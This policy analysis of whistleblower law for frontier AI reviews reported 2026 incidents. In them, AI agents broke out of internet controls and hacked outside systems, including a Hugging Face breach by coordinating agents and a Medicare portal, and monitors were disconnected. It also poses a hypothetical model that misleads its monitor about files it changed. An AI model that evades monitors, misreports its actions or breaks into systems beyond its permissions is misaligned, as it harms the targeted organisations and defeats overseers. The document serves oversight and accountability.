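OpenAI became faster at reporting hacks after the Medicare incident. Kwon told the inquiry that the company now monitors models in training in real time and notifies the organisation concerned even before it understands what happened. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that the company had alerted the government of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. In that case, a whistleblower could have warned the government at most two days sooner.

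This was a voluntary change by one company under heavy political pressure. Anthropic and Meta have also admitted that their models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). KQED pointed out in July that other developers' silence did not show that they had nothing to report. At the Australian inquiry, Anthropic said it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no breaches of Australian government websites. That may well be true, but a government can do little to check such a statement unless someone who worked on the review is willing to contradict it.

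### Dangers that nobody inside has noticed

The dates in these cases divide into a period when nobody at OpenAI knew and a period when staff knew but officials didn't:

| Incident | Days before anyone at OpenAI noticed | Days staff knew before officials did | How officials found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents getting around internet controls in May | About 18 | Up to 92 | OpenAI's technical report |
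| Hugging Face break-in | 9 | None | The victim |
| Medicare portal | 44 to 55 | 29 to 40 | OpenAI's email |
| German wiki | Not public | "Weeks" | Journalists |

Whistleblower laws can shorten the time between staff learning of an incident and officials hearing about it, but not the time before staff notice it, which depends on how well a company monitors its own models. OpenAI has been spending more than $500,000 a day on having AI models search around 50 petabytes of old records for incidents like these, and has informed more than 100 organisations of what it found. The evidence was already in the company's files, but even a law that protected every employee perfectly would not have revealed it, because nobody had read it.

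Employees can report incidents they have seen, test results and broken safety commitments early, but they can't report a danger that nobody has noticed. The May warning signs are harder to classify because members of one team saw them, but the leaders who might have connected them with the later alerts did not know about them. Whistleblower protection helps in such a case only if someone on the team understands how serious the signs are.

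Insiders can, however, report that a company isn't monitoring its models. According to Business Standard's *US House Democrats seek answers from OpenAI, Anthropic over rogue AI agents*, 29 House Democrats wrote to OpenAI on 10 August, citing a Reuters report that monitoring systems had been disconnected during some earlier tests of its models. An engineer who knew this could have told an official before anyone had discovered an escape. California law would protect that report if the company's published framework had promised monitoring. If the framework was vague, the engineer would have to argue that the lack of monitoring created a specific and substantial danger, which is difficult before anything has gone wrong.

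Some insiders foresee a kind of danger long before it occurs. Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire, told KQED about working there on what would happen once models could cheat on their tasks by breaking through the systems around them. Herbert-Voss left to start a security company partly because this was hard to defend against. The prediction described the Hugging Face breach quite well, but it would have been hard for an official to act on because it did not identify a model, a test or a date.

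### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of training, which gives a model its general knowledge. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives", according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*. Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) puts the audience for his posts at 100 million people.

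In an interview with the Wall Street Journal, which Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* relays in Greek, Coxon also said that people in the industry now use words like "crunchtime" and "endgame" for the approach to models that can improve themselves, and that matters could be out of control by the end of 2027. He had found Anthropic's safety efforts sincere, but he no longer believed that any company could responsibly build AI more capable than people unless governments stepped in or the whole industry slowed down.

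These are serious warnings from someone well placed to judge how fast the models are improving, but they do not include an incident, a test result or a broken promise that an official could have investigated. Coxon's most informative claim was that executives and senior researchers who speak carefully to the press express fear in private. Legislators could test that by questioning those people under oath. Much of the substance was already public, though, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has often warned about uncontrolled AI.

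A reply to Coxon may have told officials more. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon and said the company had no plan yet for alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. A regulator can follow up by asking Anthropic how the lack of a plan fits with its published safety framework.

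Coxon used no legal reporting channel and did not need one for what he said, because opinions about an industry are not trade secrets. Whistleblower law would have mattered if he had wanted to describe a particular unreleased model or an incident that Anthropic had kept quiet. He may not have known of any, since he worked in pretraining, at some distance from the teams that test finished models and respond to incidents. Another Anthropic researcher, who worked on safety, had left earlier in the year to write poetry and had warned, no more specifically than Coxon, that the world was in danger.

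### What Congress used

General and specific disclosures had different effects in Washington. Senators called for AI rules after warnings from Anthropic researchers, according to the headline of Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*. When lawmakers questioned a company, they relied mostly on specific facts. The House Democrats used the report about disconnected monitors. Hawley wrote to OpenAI the day after Coxon resigned, but his letter centered on METR's outside assessment of the Hugging Face breach, which described how more than 1,200 agents had coordinated. He cited researchers' broader fears to explain why the incident mattered.

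The most useful facts reached Congress through journalists and evaluators. Reuters' sources may have been employees. If so, they took a risk that no American whistleblower statute in this area covers. Employees may also have written to officials in confidence, but the public record of these incidents shows no such case.

METR's assessment left gaps that an employee could have filled. It mainly covered 7 to 13 July and did not establish when OpenAI learned that its agents were misbehaving. Hawley complained that the evaluators had been unable to question the internal model involved in 95% of the attack activity, and that OpenAI had redacted important details about it.

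The internal team that noticed the problem in May and the staff on call in June could tell Hawley's subcommittee what they saw and whom they told. But the decision to let a test continue may have been lawful, and California protects such testimony only when it concerns a violation of law. Hawley asked for OpenAI's documents by 1 October, and on that day the company fired three safety researchers, including METR's main contact. Any colleague considering talking to the subcommittee would have had to weigh the firings too.

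## How much warning insiders have given in other industries

The AI incidents of 2026 are too few to show how often insiders warn officials in time, but other industries have a longer record. Economists have counted how often employees expose corporate fraud, and investigators have worked out who knew what before some well-known engineering failures. Individual safety cases are a better guide to lead time, which is how long before the harm an official learns of the danger, because the fraud research rarely measures it.

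### Who exposes corporate fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009; final version in the *Journal of Finance*, 2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales traced how 216 alleged frauds came to light. They began with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits from 1996 to 2004, kept those against American companies with at least $750 million in assets, and dropped suits that judges dismissed or that companies settled for less than $3 million. They then read about 800 news articles per case to find whoever first forced the fraud into the open. By this test, the Enron whistleblower was the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal. Sherron Watkins, the employee usually given the credit, added details once the scandal was coming out.

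In about a third of the cases the company itself revealed the problem, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. Employees exposed 17% of the other 152 frauds, more than any other group. Journalists and industry regulators each exposed 13%, outside auditors about 10% and the SEC 7%. The figure for employees is probably too low, because if an employee secretly tipped off a journalist, the journalist would get the credit.

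Rewards seem to make employees much more likely to expose fraud. Whistleblowers can receive 15% to 30% of the money recovered under the False Claims Act, and suits under the Act are much more common in healthcare because the government buys so much of it. Employees exposed 41% of the healthcare frauds and only 14% of those elsewhere. Dyck and colleagues found that neither heavier regulation nor flatter hierarchies in healthcare explained the gap, and that weak lawsuits were no more common there. But the whole sample contains only 27 employee whistleblowers, so the 41% probably represents fewer than a dozen people.

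One study of corporate fraud found no sign that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's protection for employees had any effect. Over the same period, the share of frauds detected by auditors rose from 6% to 24%, after a new professional standard gave them more responsibility for finding fraud. The sample ended only about two years after Congress passed the law, which is too soon to conclude that protection doesn't work. Still, the contrast suggests that lawmakers who want early warning about AI should consider requiring external evaluators to report, as well as protecting employees who choose to.

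### Rewards and false alarms

Critics of paying whistleblowers expect rewards to attract baseless claims and tempt employees to bypass their employers. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, tested both objections on more than 5,000 False Claims Act suits filed between 1994 and 2012. Federal appeals courts had increased the financial incentive to blow the whistle in some parts of the country but not others, so they could compare the two before and after each ruling.

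Where rewards rose, whistleblowers filed 6.9% more suits. The Justice Department spent 36.5% longer investigating them and joined slightly more of them, and slightly more ended in settlements. If the extra suits had been mostly baseless, all three measures should have fallen. Employees were also no less likely to complain to their employer first. However, the rulings only increased a reward that was already large, so the study can't show what would happen if a government offered one for the first time, as it would have to for AI.

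Dey and colleagues also tracked up to 1,168 of the whistleblowers. Most said they had first seen their employer ignore the problem, and only 21% said they escaped retaliation. Their later income was about 8.6% lower than that of similar colleagues at the same company, a loss of about $6,500 a year, while the average whistleblower could expect a reward of about $140,000. These results are much less bleak than those of the earlier study, in which 82% of named employees said the company had fired them, forced them out or changed their duties, though that figure came from only 17 people.

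The income figure also has a weakness, because it is estimated from the typical income of each person's neighbourhood. It would hardly change if an AI engineer lost several million dollars in shares but kept the same house.

### Companies that receive more internal reports

Governments also have reason to care how well companies' internal reporting channels work. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports by employees of more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies that received more reports had fewer serious lawsuits and paid less in government fines.

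*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) summarises an earlier version of the research, written up by the two researchers themselves. Companies whose use of internal whistleblowing systems was one standard deviation higher had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4% less in settlements. They did not produce more reports to regulators.

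The research shows only an association. Managers who encourage complaints may also run their companies better in other ways, which would reduce lawsuits even if nobody used the system. But the research suggests that officials should not treat a large number of internal reports at an AI company as a bad sign. It would be more worrying if a developer with thousands of employees received no safety reports in a year.

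### The SEC's reward programme

The SEC runs the American whistleblower programme that lawmakers most often take as a model. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in the year to September 2025, of which about 12,000 came from just two people, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). It awarded more than $60 million to 48 people that year. The year before, it awarded over $255 million to 47 people, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024).

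The SEC's 2025 figures don't include the money recovered with whistleblowers' help. Awards are 10% to 30% of the money collected, so $60 million in awards implies recoveries of between $200 million and $600 million.

Even without the two prolific senders, the SEC received about 300 tips for every person it paid. This ratio only roughly indicates how much sorting is involved, because awards are usually for tips from earlier years. The SEC has specialists to sort tips, and an AI office that offered money for them would soon need specialists too.

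Some features of the SEC's whistleblower programme favour early reports. One whistleblower received about $2 million for a tip that led the SEC to open an investigation and alerted it to a possible ongoing fraud. The SEC also reduced eight awards that year because the whistleblower had waited too long. Congress could use the same penalty to discourage AI employees from letting a violation grow before reporting it. Other features favour reports that bring in money. Another whistleblower saved investigators a great deal of time but received nothing because the SEC had collected nothing.

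The award an employee can expect also depends on how generous the SEC is at the time. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* reported that the SEC turned down all 24 claims it decided in the last three months of 2025. Wang (2026), in *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*, reported that by August 2026 total payments for the fiscal year were slightly ahead of the previous year's, but the average award had fallen to a record low.

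### Retaliation complaints at the Labor Department

The Labor Department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has published the outcomes of retaliation complaints up to fiscal 2023. The last column of the table covers AIR21, the aviation law whose procedure the AI bill borrows.

| Outcome | All laws, 2023 | Sarbanes-Oxley, 2018–2023 | AIR21, 2018–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upheld | 23 (0.6%) | 9 (1%) | 13 (3%) |
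| Settled | 868 (24%) | 156 (19%) | 81 (17%) |
| Dismissed | 2,154 (59%) | 466 (58%) | 330 (68%) |
| Withdrawn | 562 (15%) | 83 (10%) | 60 (12%) |
| Moved to federal court | 42 (1%) | 89 (11%) | None |
| Total | 3,649 | 803 | 484 |

The department upheld nine Sarbanes-Oxley complaints in six years, and an employee who knows this might reasonably decide to keep quiet. That count somewhat understates how often workers succeed, because employers often settle the strongest cases and some workers take theirs to court, which leaves the department to decide the weaker ones. Even so, workers got a settlement or a favourable decision in only about a fifth of the Sarbanes-Oxley cases.

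In fiscal 2025 the department took on 3,352 new cases and finished 3,245. The average open case was 151 days old, down from 187 a year earlier, according to OSHA's budget request for 2027. The whistleblower laws set deadlines of 30 to 90 days for investigations, but the department can still issue findings after they pass, according to J. J. Keller's *Whistleblower Protection Program* (2024). Appeals take longer. Congress's audit agency, GAO, found that in fiscal 2007 the first level of appeal took about nine months on average and the next took from 30 days to more than five years. Those figures are old, but nothing suggests that appeals have become quick since.

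The administration has asked Congress to cut the whistleblower staff from 114 to 76 and to move enforcement of 24 of their 25 laws to a new Office of Civil Rights. If Congress agreed, that office would probably also handle complaints under a new AI law, and its investigators would have to judge whether an engineer's fear about a model was reasonable.

### The Hyundai engineer

Kim Gwang-ho, an engineer at Hyundai in South Korea, is one of the clearest examples of an insider who gave a safety regulator something it could use. The events ran as follows:

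- **September 2015:** Hyundai recalled about 470,000 vehicles in the United States. Debris from manufacturing could block the oil supply in its Theta II engines, which might then stall or catch fire.
- **2016:** Kim flew to Washington with an internal report by Hyundai's quality control team and told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, that the company was not doing enough about the defect.
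- **Spring 2017:** Hyundai and its affiliate Kia recalled about 1.2 million more vehicles. NHTSA opened an investigation into how they had handled the recalls.
- **November 2020:** The companies accepted penalties of $210 million, of which $137 million was for fines and safety improvements.
- **November 2021:** NHTSA paid Kim more than $24 million, its first whistleblower award.

Hyundai's quality staff knew about the wider problem before Kim told anyone outside the company. Posky (2021), in *NHTSA Gives Hyundai Safety Whistleblower $24 Million*, describes the document Kim carried, and Fox Business' *Hyundai whistleblower gets $24 million from NHTSA in engine recall case* reports that he also gave NHTSA evidence that led to the penalties. The Hill's *Hyundai whistleblower awarded $24M for raising safety concerns* reports that NHTSA found the companies had delayed recalls and given inaccurate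 information.

The regulator already knew that some of these engines could fail. Kim told it that the defect was more serious than Hyundai's response implied and that people inside the company knew this. His warning came too late for drivers whose engines had already failed, but for owners of the 1.2 million vehicles in the second recall, it came up to about a year before the companies acted.

His report may not have caused that recall, since the regulator was also receiving complaints from drivers. Constantine Cannon, the law firm that represented him, says NHTSA relied on his information. The firm has an interest in saying so, but the agency gave him the highest share the law allows, 30%, according to NBC Philadelphia's *US Regulators Award Hyundai-Kia Whistleblower $24M in Engine Recall Case*.

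Kim's report was easy for NHTSA to use because the agency had engineers who could understand it and a recall to compare it with. American law also requires a carmaker to tell the agency within five working days of finding a safety defect, so Kim only had to show that Hyundai had known about a defect and waited too long to report it.

### Boeing's 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without any command from the pilots. A House of Representatives committee that investigated for 18 months reported in September 2020 that people at Boeing had seen parts of the problem years earlier:

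| Date | What somebody at Boeing knew | Time before the first crash |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | In a simulator, a test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result "catastrophic" | Almost 6 years |
| December 2015 | An engineer asked colleagues whether one faulty sensor could set off MCAS | 2 years 10 months |
| November 2016 | The chief technical pilot discovered that MCAS worked at lower speeds than he had told the regulator | Almost 2 years |
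| June 2018 | A factory manager told the head of the 737 programme that overworked staff were making mistakes, and urged him to stop production | Under 5 months |

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the aircraft in March 2017, and none of these warnings reached it before the first crash on 29 October 2018. The chief technical pilot wrote to a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to regulators. Boeing gave the FAA that message in October 2019, seven months after the second crash. Prosecutors charged the pilot with fraud, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

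The factory manager came closest to acting as a whistleblower. He complained to his management, and later to the chief executive and the board, but did not approach regulators until after the first crash. Investigators did not find that the production problems he described had caused either crash, so an earlier report from him might not have saved anyone.

The simulator result is the most troubling of the four. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond to such a failure within about four seconds, but a test pilot had taken more than ten. Some of the Boeing employees who knew this were "authorized representatives", whom the FAA trusted to check compliance on its behalf. They had a direct channel to the regulator and a duty to use it, but they didn't report the result. They may not have realised how much it mattered, or may have assumed that later design changes had dealt with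 it.

Legal protection was also unclear at the time. AIR21 covered airlines and their contractors, and Congress did not plainly extend it to aircraft manufacturers until December 2020. A clearer law probably would not have changed much, because most of the people involved don't seem to have wanted to report anything.

An earlier report might not have been enough anyway. The FAA learned about the danger of MCAS soon after the first crash. In December 2018 it estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer as many as 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and a second one crashed on 10 March 2019, 132 days after the first.

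### The cases nobody can count

Nearly everything known about whistleblowers comes from cases in which somebody spoke up. Dyck and colleagues point out that these people presumably expected to gain more than they lost, so their experiences make whistleblowing look safer and more rewarding than it would be for the average employee. Their study also could not count frauds that nobody discovered or that companies stopped before the public heard of them.

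Known cases can make early warnings from insiders look either more or less common than they are. Insiders who stay silent about a danger that never causes visible harm leave no record, so the known cases exaggerate how often people speak up. But successful warnings are also easy to miss. If a Boeing engineer had persuaded the FAA in 2016 to require a second sensor for MCAS, hardly anyone outside the industry would have heard of the system.

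Investigators can avoid part of the problem by starting with a disaster and working back to see who knew, as the House committee did with Boeing. OpenAI used much the same method in its account of the Hugging Face breach, though it was investigating itself. Cases chosen this way include people who said nothing, but leave out every danger that somebody stopped in time. It would be better to ask a random sample of employees, anonymously, whether they had seen a serious safety problem in the past year and whom they had told. Running this survey at the main AI companies would give a rough idea of how many warnings never reach officials.

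### What carries over to AI

Only a few companies train the most capable models, so one well-placed insider can tell a government about a much larger share of the industry than a single employee in banking or healthcare could. But having so few companies also makes it easier for an employer to guess who reported it, and a whistleblower whom two or three companies refuse to hire may have to leave frontier work. In the False Claims Act research, 35% of the whistleblowers whose careers the study could follow took their next job in another industry. An AI researcher who did that would usually take a large pay cut.

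On the other hand, AI researchers are in demand and often move between companies, so losing a job probably hurts them less than it would a factory engineer. They may also have enough savings to refuse a bad exit agreement. But the most valuable part of their pay is often shares they have not yet earned, and the average False Claims Act reward of $140,000 would be small by comparison. A reward as large as Kim's would matter to them, but he received his five years after his report.

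AI company employees should be able to provide similarly persuasive evidence. Kim's report was persuasive because it was his employer's own document, and AI companies keep logs, test results and internal messages that could serve the same purpose. An official with access to the model could even repeat a test, which is harder to do with an engine fire. But documents may not be enough without the expertise to interpret them. Boeing's simulator result was also documented, but only a specialist would have seen that the difference between four seconds and ten could bring down an aircraft.

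The biggest difference is that the United States has no federal regulator for frontier AI. NHTSA could demand documents from Hyundai and fine it, and the FAA could ground an aircraft. An American official who received an equally good report about a dangerous model could often do little except ask the company about it. Regulators also find problems themselves. Industry regulators found 13% of the frauds in the study by Dyck and colleagues, sometimes while investigating something else. A government without such an agency has to rely more on insiders.

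AI companies also have few duties as clear as the carmaker's five-day deadline. California's 15-day rule is similar in form, but it mostly applies only after somebody has been hurt. For other dangers, an insider has to persuade an official that the risk is serious, which is much harder than showing that a company missed a deadline.

Finally, fraud and engine defects do their damage gradually. The SEC can protect future investors years after a fraud began, and a late recall still helps drivers whose engines haven't failed yet. Many AI problems will probably be like this, including agents that break into one outside system after another. A tip that comes after the first incident can prevent later ones. But a model that helps someone release a dangerous pathogen may cause most of its harm in one event. A report a week later would help investigators but would come too late to serve as a warning.

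## One safety concern taken through each law

In this hypothetical case, a safety researcher at a large frontier developer in San Francisco reads logs from a model that the company has not released but its engineers use every day to write code. An automated monitor checks the model's account of each task. The researcher finds that the model sometimes misleads the monitor, for example by reporting that it only read a file when it had changed it. This happened in ordinary work, not in a test designed to provoke deception. Her managers accept the finding but postpone a fix until after a product launch two months away. The model has not hurt anyone, and she doesn't know whether it could kill or injure 50 people.

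New York's section 740 and the EU directive would not protect her in San Francisco, so the table shows how those two laws would apply if she did the same job in Manhattan or in an EU country whose law goes no further than the directive. S. 1792 is the pending federal bill as introduced. The table covers only the case where the company has kept every promise in its published safety framework.

| Law | Is she covered? | Can she report this? | To whom? | What she risks | What she could recover |
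|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1102.5 | Yes | Only as a suspected breach of law, such as an unreported incident | Any government agency, managers, colleagues who can investigate | A court decides that she reported only a danger | Damages, a court order, up to $10,000 |
| SB 53 | Almost certainly | Arguably | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, covered colleagues who can investigate | A court decides that she had too little reason to fear harm on that scale | A court order restoring her job, legal fees, probably damages |
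| Section 740 | Yes | Probably | Managers first, then almost any public body, including Congress | Paying the company's legal fees if her claim is baseless | Her job, lost pay, legal costs, up to $10,000, sometimes punitive damages |
| EU directive | Yes | Possibly | The company's channel, national authorities, the AI Office | A court decides that she had no good reason to think EU law applied | Compensation under national law |
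| S. 1792 | Yes | Probably | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers | A jury decides that a delayed fix was an appropriate response | Her job, double back pay, damages, legal costs |

### What she has to believe

Under SB 53, her difficulty is the threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. She does not have to estimate the number of casualties to meet it, but she needs some reason to think harm on that scale could happen.

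Other facts about the model could give her one. If the model has internet access and the company's own tests show that it can break into hospital networks, then, because it hides its actions from the monitor, it might plausibly escape its developer's control and do great harm. Without such facts, she can show only that a coding assistant lies about its work, which a judge could see as a quality problem. A careful lawyer would tell her to describe in her report how the model could cause mass harm and to say how unsure she is.

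She could also report a breach of SB 53's duty to tell the state about deceptive models within 15 days. If her managers accept her finding on 1 March, she has no breach to report until the deadline passes on 16 March. After that, section 1102.5 would also protect any colleague who reported the missed deadline. The casualty threshold still matters, but the test may be slightly easier to meet because she has to argue only that the deception increased the risk.

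SB 53 requires the company to file its report on time, but not to fix the model unless its framework promises a fix. If the company files on time and its framework promises no fix, the employee would have to base her disclosure on the danger itself rather than on a violation of the law.

The model's size also matters because the 15-day duty applies only to models above SB 53's computing threshold. The whistleblower chapter, as FindLaw (2026) reproduces it, refers to any "foundation model", a category with no such threshold. If the deceptive model is a smaller one that a frontier developer built for its engineers, the company has no duty to tell the state about the incident, but the researcher may still report the danger. She might then be the only person likely to tell officials.

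Section 740 and S. 1792 have no casualty threshold, but her report must still be specific. A false statement about a file endangers nobody by itself, so she would need to explain where the code goes and what it could damage. She has already told her managers, as New York's section 740 requires. The company could argue that two months is a reasonable time to correct the problem. She would reply that her managers know about it and have chosen to leave the model running.

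S. 1792 fits her case best because it protects reports of a failure to respond appropriately to a danger. The bill does not define "appropriately". A jury might well accept the delay if the company had cut off the model's internet access while it waited, but she would have a strong case if the company had changed nothing.

The outcome under the EU directive is the hardest of the five to predict, because the AI Act may not apply to a model that the company uses only internally. But the directive protects someone who had reasonable grounds to believe that her report fell within its scope, so the employee could be wrong about the AI Act and still be protected.

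### Changing one fact at a time

**She is a contractor.** Neither California law would protect her unless a court decided she was an employee, but the other three laws would cover her if she is self-employed. A freelancer who reported the same logs would therefore be protected in Manhattan but not in San Francisco.

If she works for an external evaluator, only the EU directive could protect both her and her organisation. The American laws would at most stop her employer from firing her, and the developer could still end its contract with her organisation. The developer's employees could not help much either, because SB 53 does not count giving a model to an outside organisation mainly for evaluation as deploying it. The developer would not have to publish a transparency report, so its employees would have no published account of the evaluator's role to correct.

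**The company has broken its published framework.** Suppose the company had promised in its framework to stop using any model that deceived its monitors. This change would help her the most. She would no longer need to argue about casualties, any colleague could report the breach, and the federal trade-secret immunity would probably cover logs she gave an official in confidence.

Companies may redact parts of a published framework to protect trade secrets or security, but they must keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could compare the employee's report with the redacted passages. If the company weakened the promise after she raised her concern, the timing of the published change would help her case.

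The broken promise matters less under S. 1792, which counts only violations of federal law, but it would still help show that the company had responded badly.

**She goes to a journalist.** Of the five laws, only the EU directive could protect her, and only in the few situations where it allows public disclosure. In the United States, a leak could also weaken her protection for a report she had already made. If she writes to the attorney general in March, speaks to a reporter in April, and is fired in May, the company could defend itself by proving that it had "legitimate, independent reasons" to fire her anyway. A leak of confidential information would be an obvious reason to cite.

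### Where her report goes

Even when the law protects the researcher, what happens to the model depends on the official who receives her report, and the American officials who might receive it vary widely in what they can do.

| Recipient | Staff who could assess the logs | Can it demand documents? | Can it stop the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California attorney general | A few, if legislators fund them | Yes, when investigating a possible violation | Only through a court, if the company broke the law |
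| California Office of Emergency Services | Very few | SB 53 gives it no such power | No |
| U.S. Labor Department | No AI specialists for this work | Only about the retaliation | No |
| Congressional committees | Few | Yes, by subpoena | No, short of passing a law |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Yes | No | No |

### The California attorney general

The governor's budget for 2026–27 proposed eight permanent posts and $2.2 million for the attorney general's department to carry out SB 53, according to the California State Assembly's *Hearing Agenda* (2026) for a budget subcommittee. The new staff would review whistleblower complaints, write the yearly report on them and enforce the law. The department has about 6,100 posts in total. Subcommittee staff in both houses recommended leaving the decision on the request for later in the budget process.

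The department also expected to need $250,000 for outside consultants with deep technical expertise. In a separate request, for investigations of social media companies, it estimated that experts in computer science and related fields would charge $500 to $1,000 an hour or more. At those rates, $250,000 would buy 250 to 500 hours, or about six to twelve weeks of one person's full-time work. That is enough to examine the researcher's logs carefully, but not to do the same for dozens of reports a year.

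The department had earlier estimated the cost of a larger AI programme, which SB 69, a 2025 bill, would have created in the attorney general's office. The department said it would need 28 staff and $7 million a year, and could not start without new money, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill. The Assembly Appropriations Committee held the bill in August 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB69* (2025). SB 69 was not limited to frontier models, so the eight posts proposed for SB 53 are not a smaller version of the same programme. But the estimate gives some idea of what the department thought a serious AI office would cost.

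If the researcher called the state's whistleblower hotline, the attorney general's staff would normally refer her report to the appropriate authority, but it is hard to say which authority that is when the danger breaks no law. The Institute for Law & AI concludes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene without a legal violation, that the emergency office has no clear power to make companies change their behaviour, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks.

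Her case does give the attorney general a possible violation to investigate, because the company may have failed to report the deception. The attorney general's office can easily check this first by asking the emergency office whether the company has filed a report. If it hasn't, the attorney general can use the state's general investigative powers to subpoena the logs. Deciding whether the deception materially increased a catastrophic risk would take an expert.

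SB 53 lets the attorney general seek financial penalties but does not provide for an order to switch off a model. The attorney general's department expects to enforce some other new technology laws through California's Unfair Competition Law, under which a court can order a company to stop an unlawful business practice. Because the act preserves existing remedies, the attorney general could try the same with SB 53. A court could then order the company to file its incident report or keep a promise in its framework, but it would have little basis for ordering a fix that no law or framework requires.

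### The Office of Emergency Services

The emergency office runs an online portal where companies and the public can report critical safety incidents in confidence, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Under SB 53, the office must review reports from companies but "may" review those from the public. The researcher could use the portal, but the office is not on SB 53's list of recipients, so she would be protected there only for reporting a suspected breach of law.

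The California State Senate's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) describes a request for two positions and $618,000 a year to set up and run the reporting system. According to the administration, the bill's earlier financial analysis left out this cost because of late amendments. Two people could log reports and forward the serious ones, but could not examine many models.

Large developers also send the office confidential summaries of the risks of using their models internally. Before late amendments, the bill would have required companies to publish these risk assessments, according to an analysis from the California Legislature. Officials could compare the company's summary with the researcher's account, which could make her report much more valuable. If the summary described the monitoring as reliable after her managers had accepted her finding, the company might have made a misleading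 statement, which is a violation.

But SB 53 makes this comparison awkward. The attorney general may send the researcher's report to other state agencies, including the emergency office. The law does not list the confidential summaries among the documents that office may pass on, and it requires the office to restrict them to staff who need to know. The emergency office's two new employees would therefore be the most natural people to make the comparison, unless the attorney general demanded the summary from the company.

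Ganz and Koch hope that the emergency office will do more. They write that SB 53 lets it specify the details of companies' required assessments, so that companies would have to look for the dangers that employees now have to report. The law's final text doesn't seem to support this. Companies design their own assessments and can propose their own schedule for sending summaries. The office can make rules only to accept compliance with equivalent federal rules on incident reporting. Detailed requirements would probably need a new law.

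### Federal recipients

**The Labor Department** would hear from the researcher only after the company had retaliated against her. Today she could complain there only if another statute applied, such as Sarbanes-Oxley for a report of fraud at a listed company. Under S. 1792, the department would investigate the retaliation but would have no mandate to examine the model.

The bill borrows its procedure from an aviation law that requires the department to notify the Federal Aviation Administration of each complaint and the evidence behind it. The version of the bill introduced in the U.S. Senate requires notice only to the people named in the complaint, including the employer. The department could therefore spend months investigating a complaint about a deceptive model without having to tell anyone with expertise in such models. Congress could fix this by requiring the department to send a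 copy of each complaint to a technical agency.

**Congressional committees** can subpoena the logs and question the managers who postponed the fix. They cannot order a company to change a model, and an individual member without a committee's backing can only ask questions. Committee staff are mostly lawyers and policy specialists. In the Hugging Face inquiry, Senator Hawley relied on METR's outside assessment for the technical facts. Committees can also ask GAO for technical help, but its reviews often take months, and the company plans to fix the model in two months.

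SB 53 may not cover reports to members of Congress, so she could lose her protection by going to the recipient with the strongest power to demand documents. S. 1792 would cover those reports.

**The Center for AI Standards and Innovation** has people who test advanced models and could quickly understand what she had found. As a federal authority, it is on SB 53's list of recipients. But it works with developers by agreement, so the company could refuse a request for access to the model. Asking about one unreleased model's behaviour towards its monitor might also reveal that somebody had talked. The centre has no legal power to demand the logs, impose a fine or stop engineers from using the model.

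### Does protection help without a capable recipient?

Ganz and Koch write that an office receiving such a report must be able to understand it, check whether it is true, and decide what to do. No American recipient can do all three in the researcher's case. The centre could understand her report but couldn't compel the company to let it test the model. The attorney general could obtain the logs but would have to hire someone to interpret them, and would have no clear remedy if the company had obeyed the law.

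A weak recipient can also discourage later reports. If she risks her career and hears nothing for six months, her colleagues will probably conclude that the risk wasn't worth taking. Ganz and Koch suggest that American insiders might take their concerns to the EU's AI Office if the United States has no expert body to receive them. The AI Office has stronger powers, but it could not protect her and might have no authority over an unreleased model.

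A report can be useful even when the recipient has little power. A company that has postponed a fix for commercial reasons may change its mind when the attorney general asks for the logs. The request would go to the company's lawyers and probably to its senior executives, who may never have heard of the problem. An official's request might have had that effect at OpenAI before the Hugging Face breach. To apply this kind of pressure, an office needs someone who can recognise a serious report and write a precise letter, but it doesn't need a laboratory.

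Reports can also inform lawmakers. The attorney general's yearly figures will show how many reports the office reviewed but probably little about any particular model. A more useful provision lets the attorney general send individual reports to the legislature and the governor, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. Legislators would learn from the researcher's report that a company can discover that a model deceives its monitors, tell the state on time, and lawfully keep using the model. They could act on that, although probably not before the company fixed the problem itself.

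The sceptics are therefore mostly right about her case as first described, in which the company has decided to wait and may have broken no law. An official could ask questions but could not require a fix. The sceptics are much less persuasive if the company has violated its framework or hidden the problem from the state, because the attorney general then has a violation to pursue and a reason to demand evidence.

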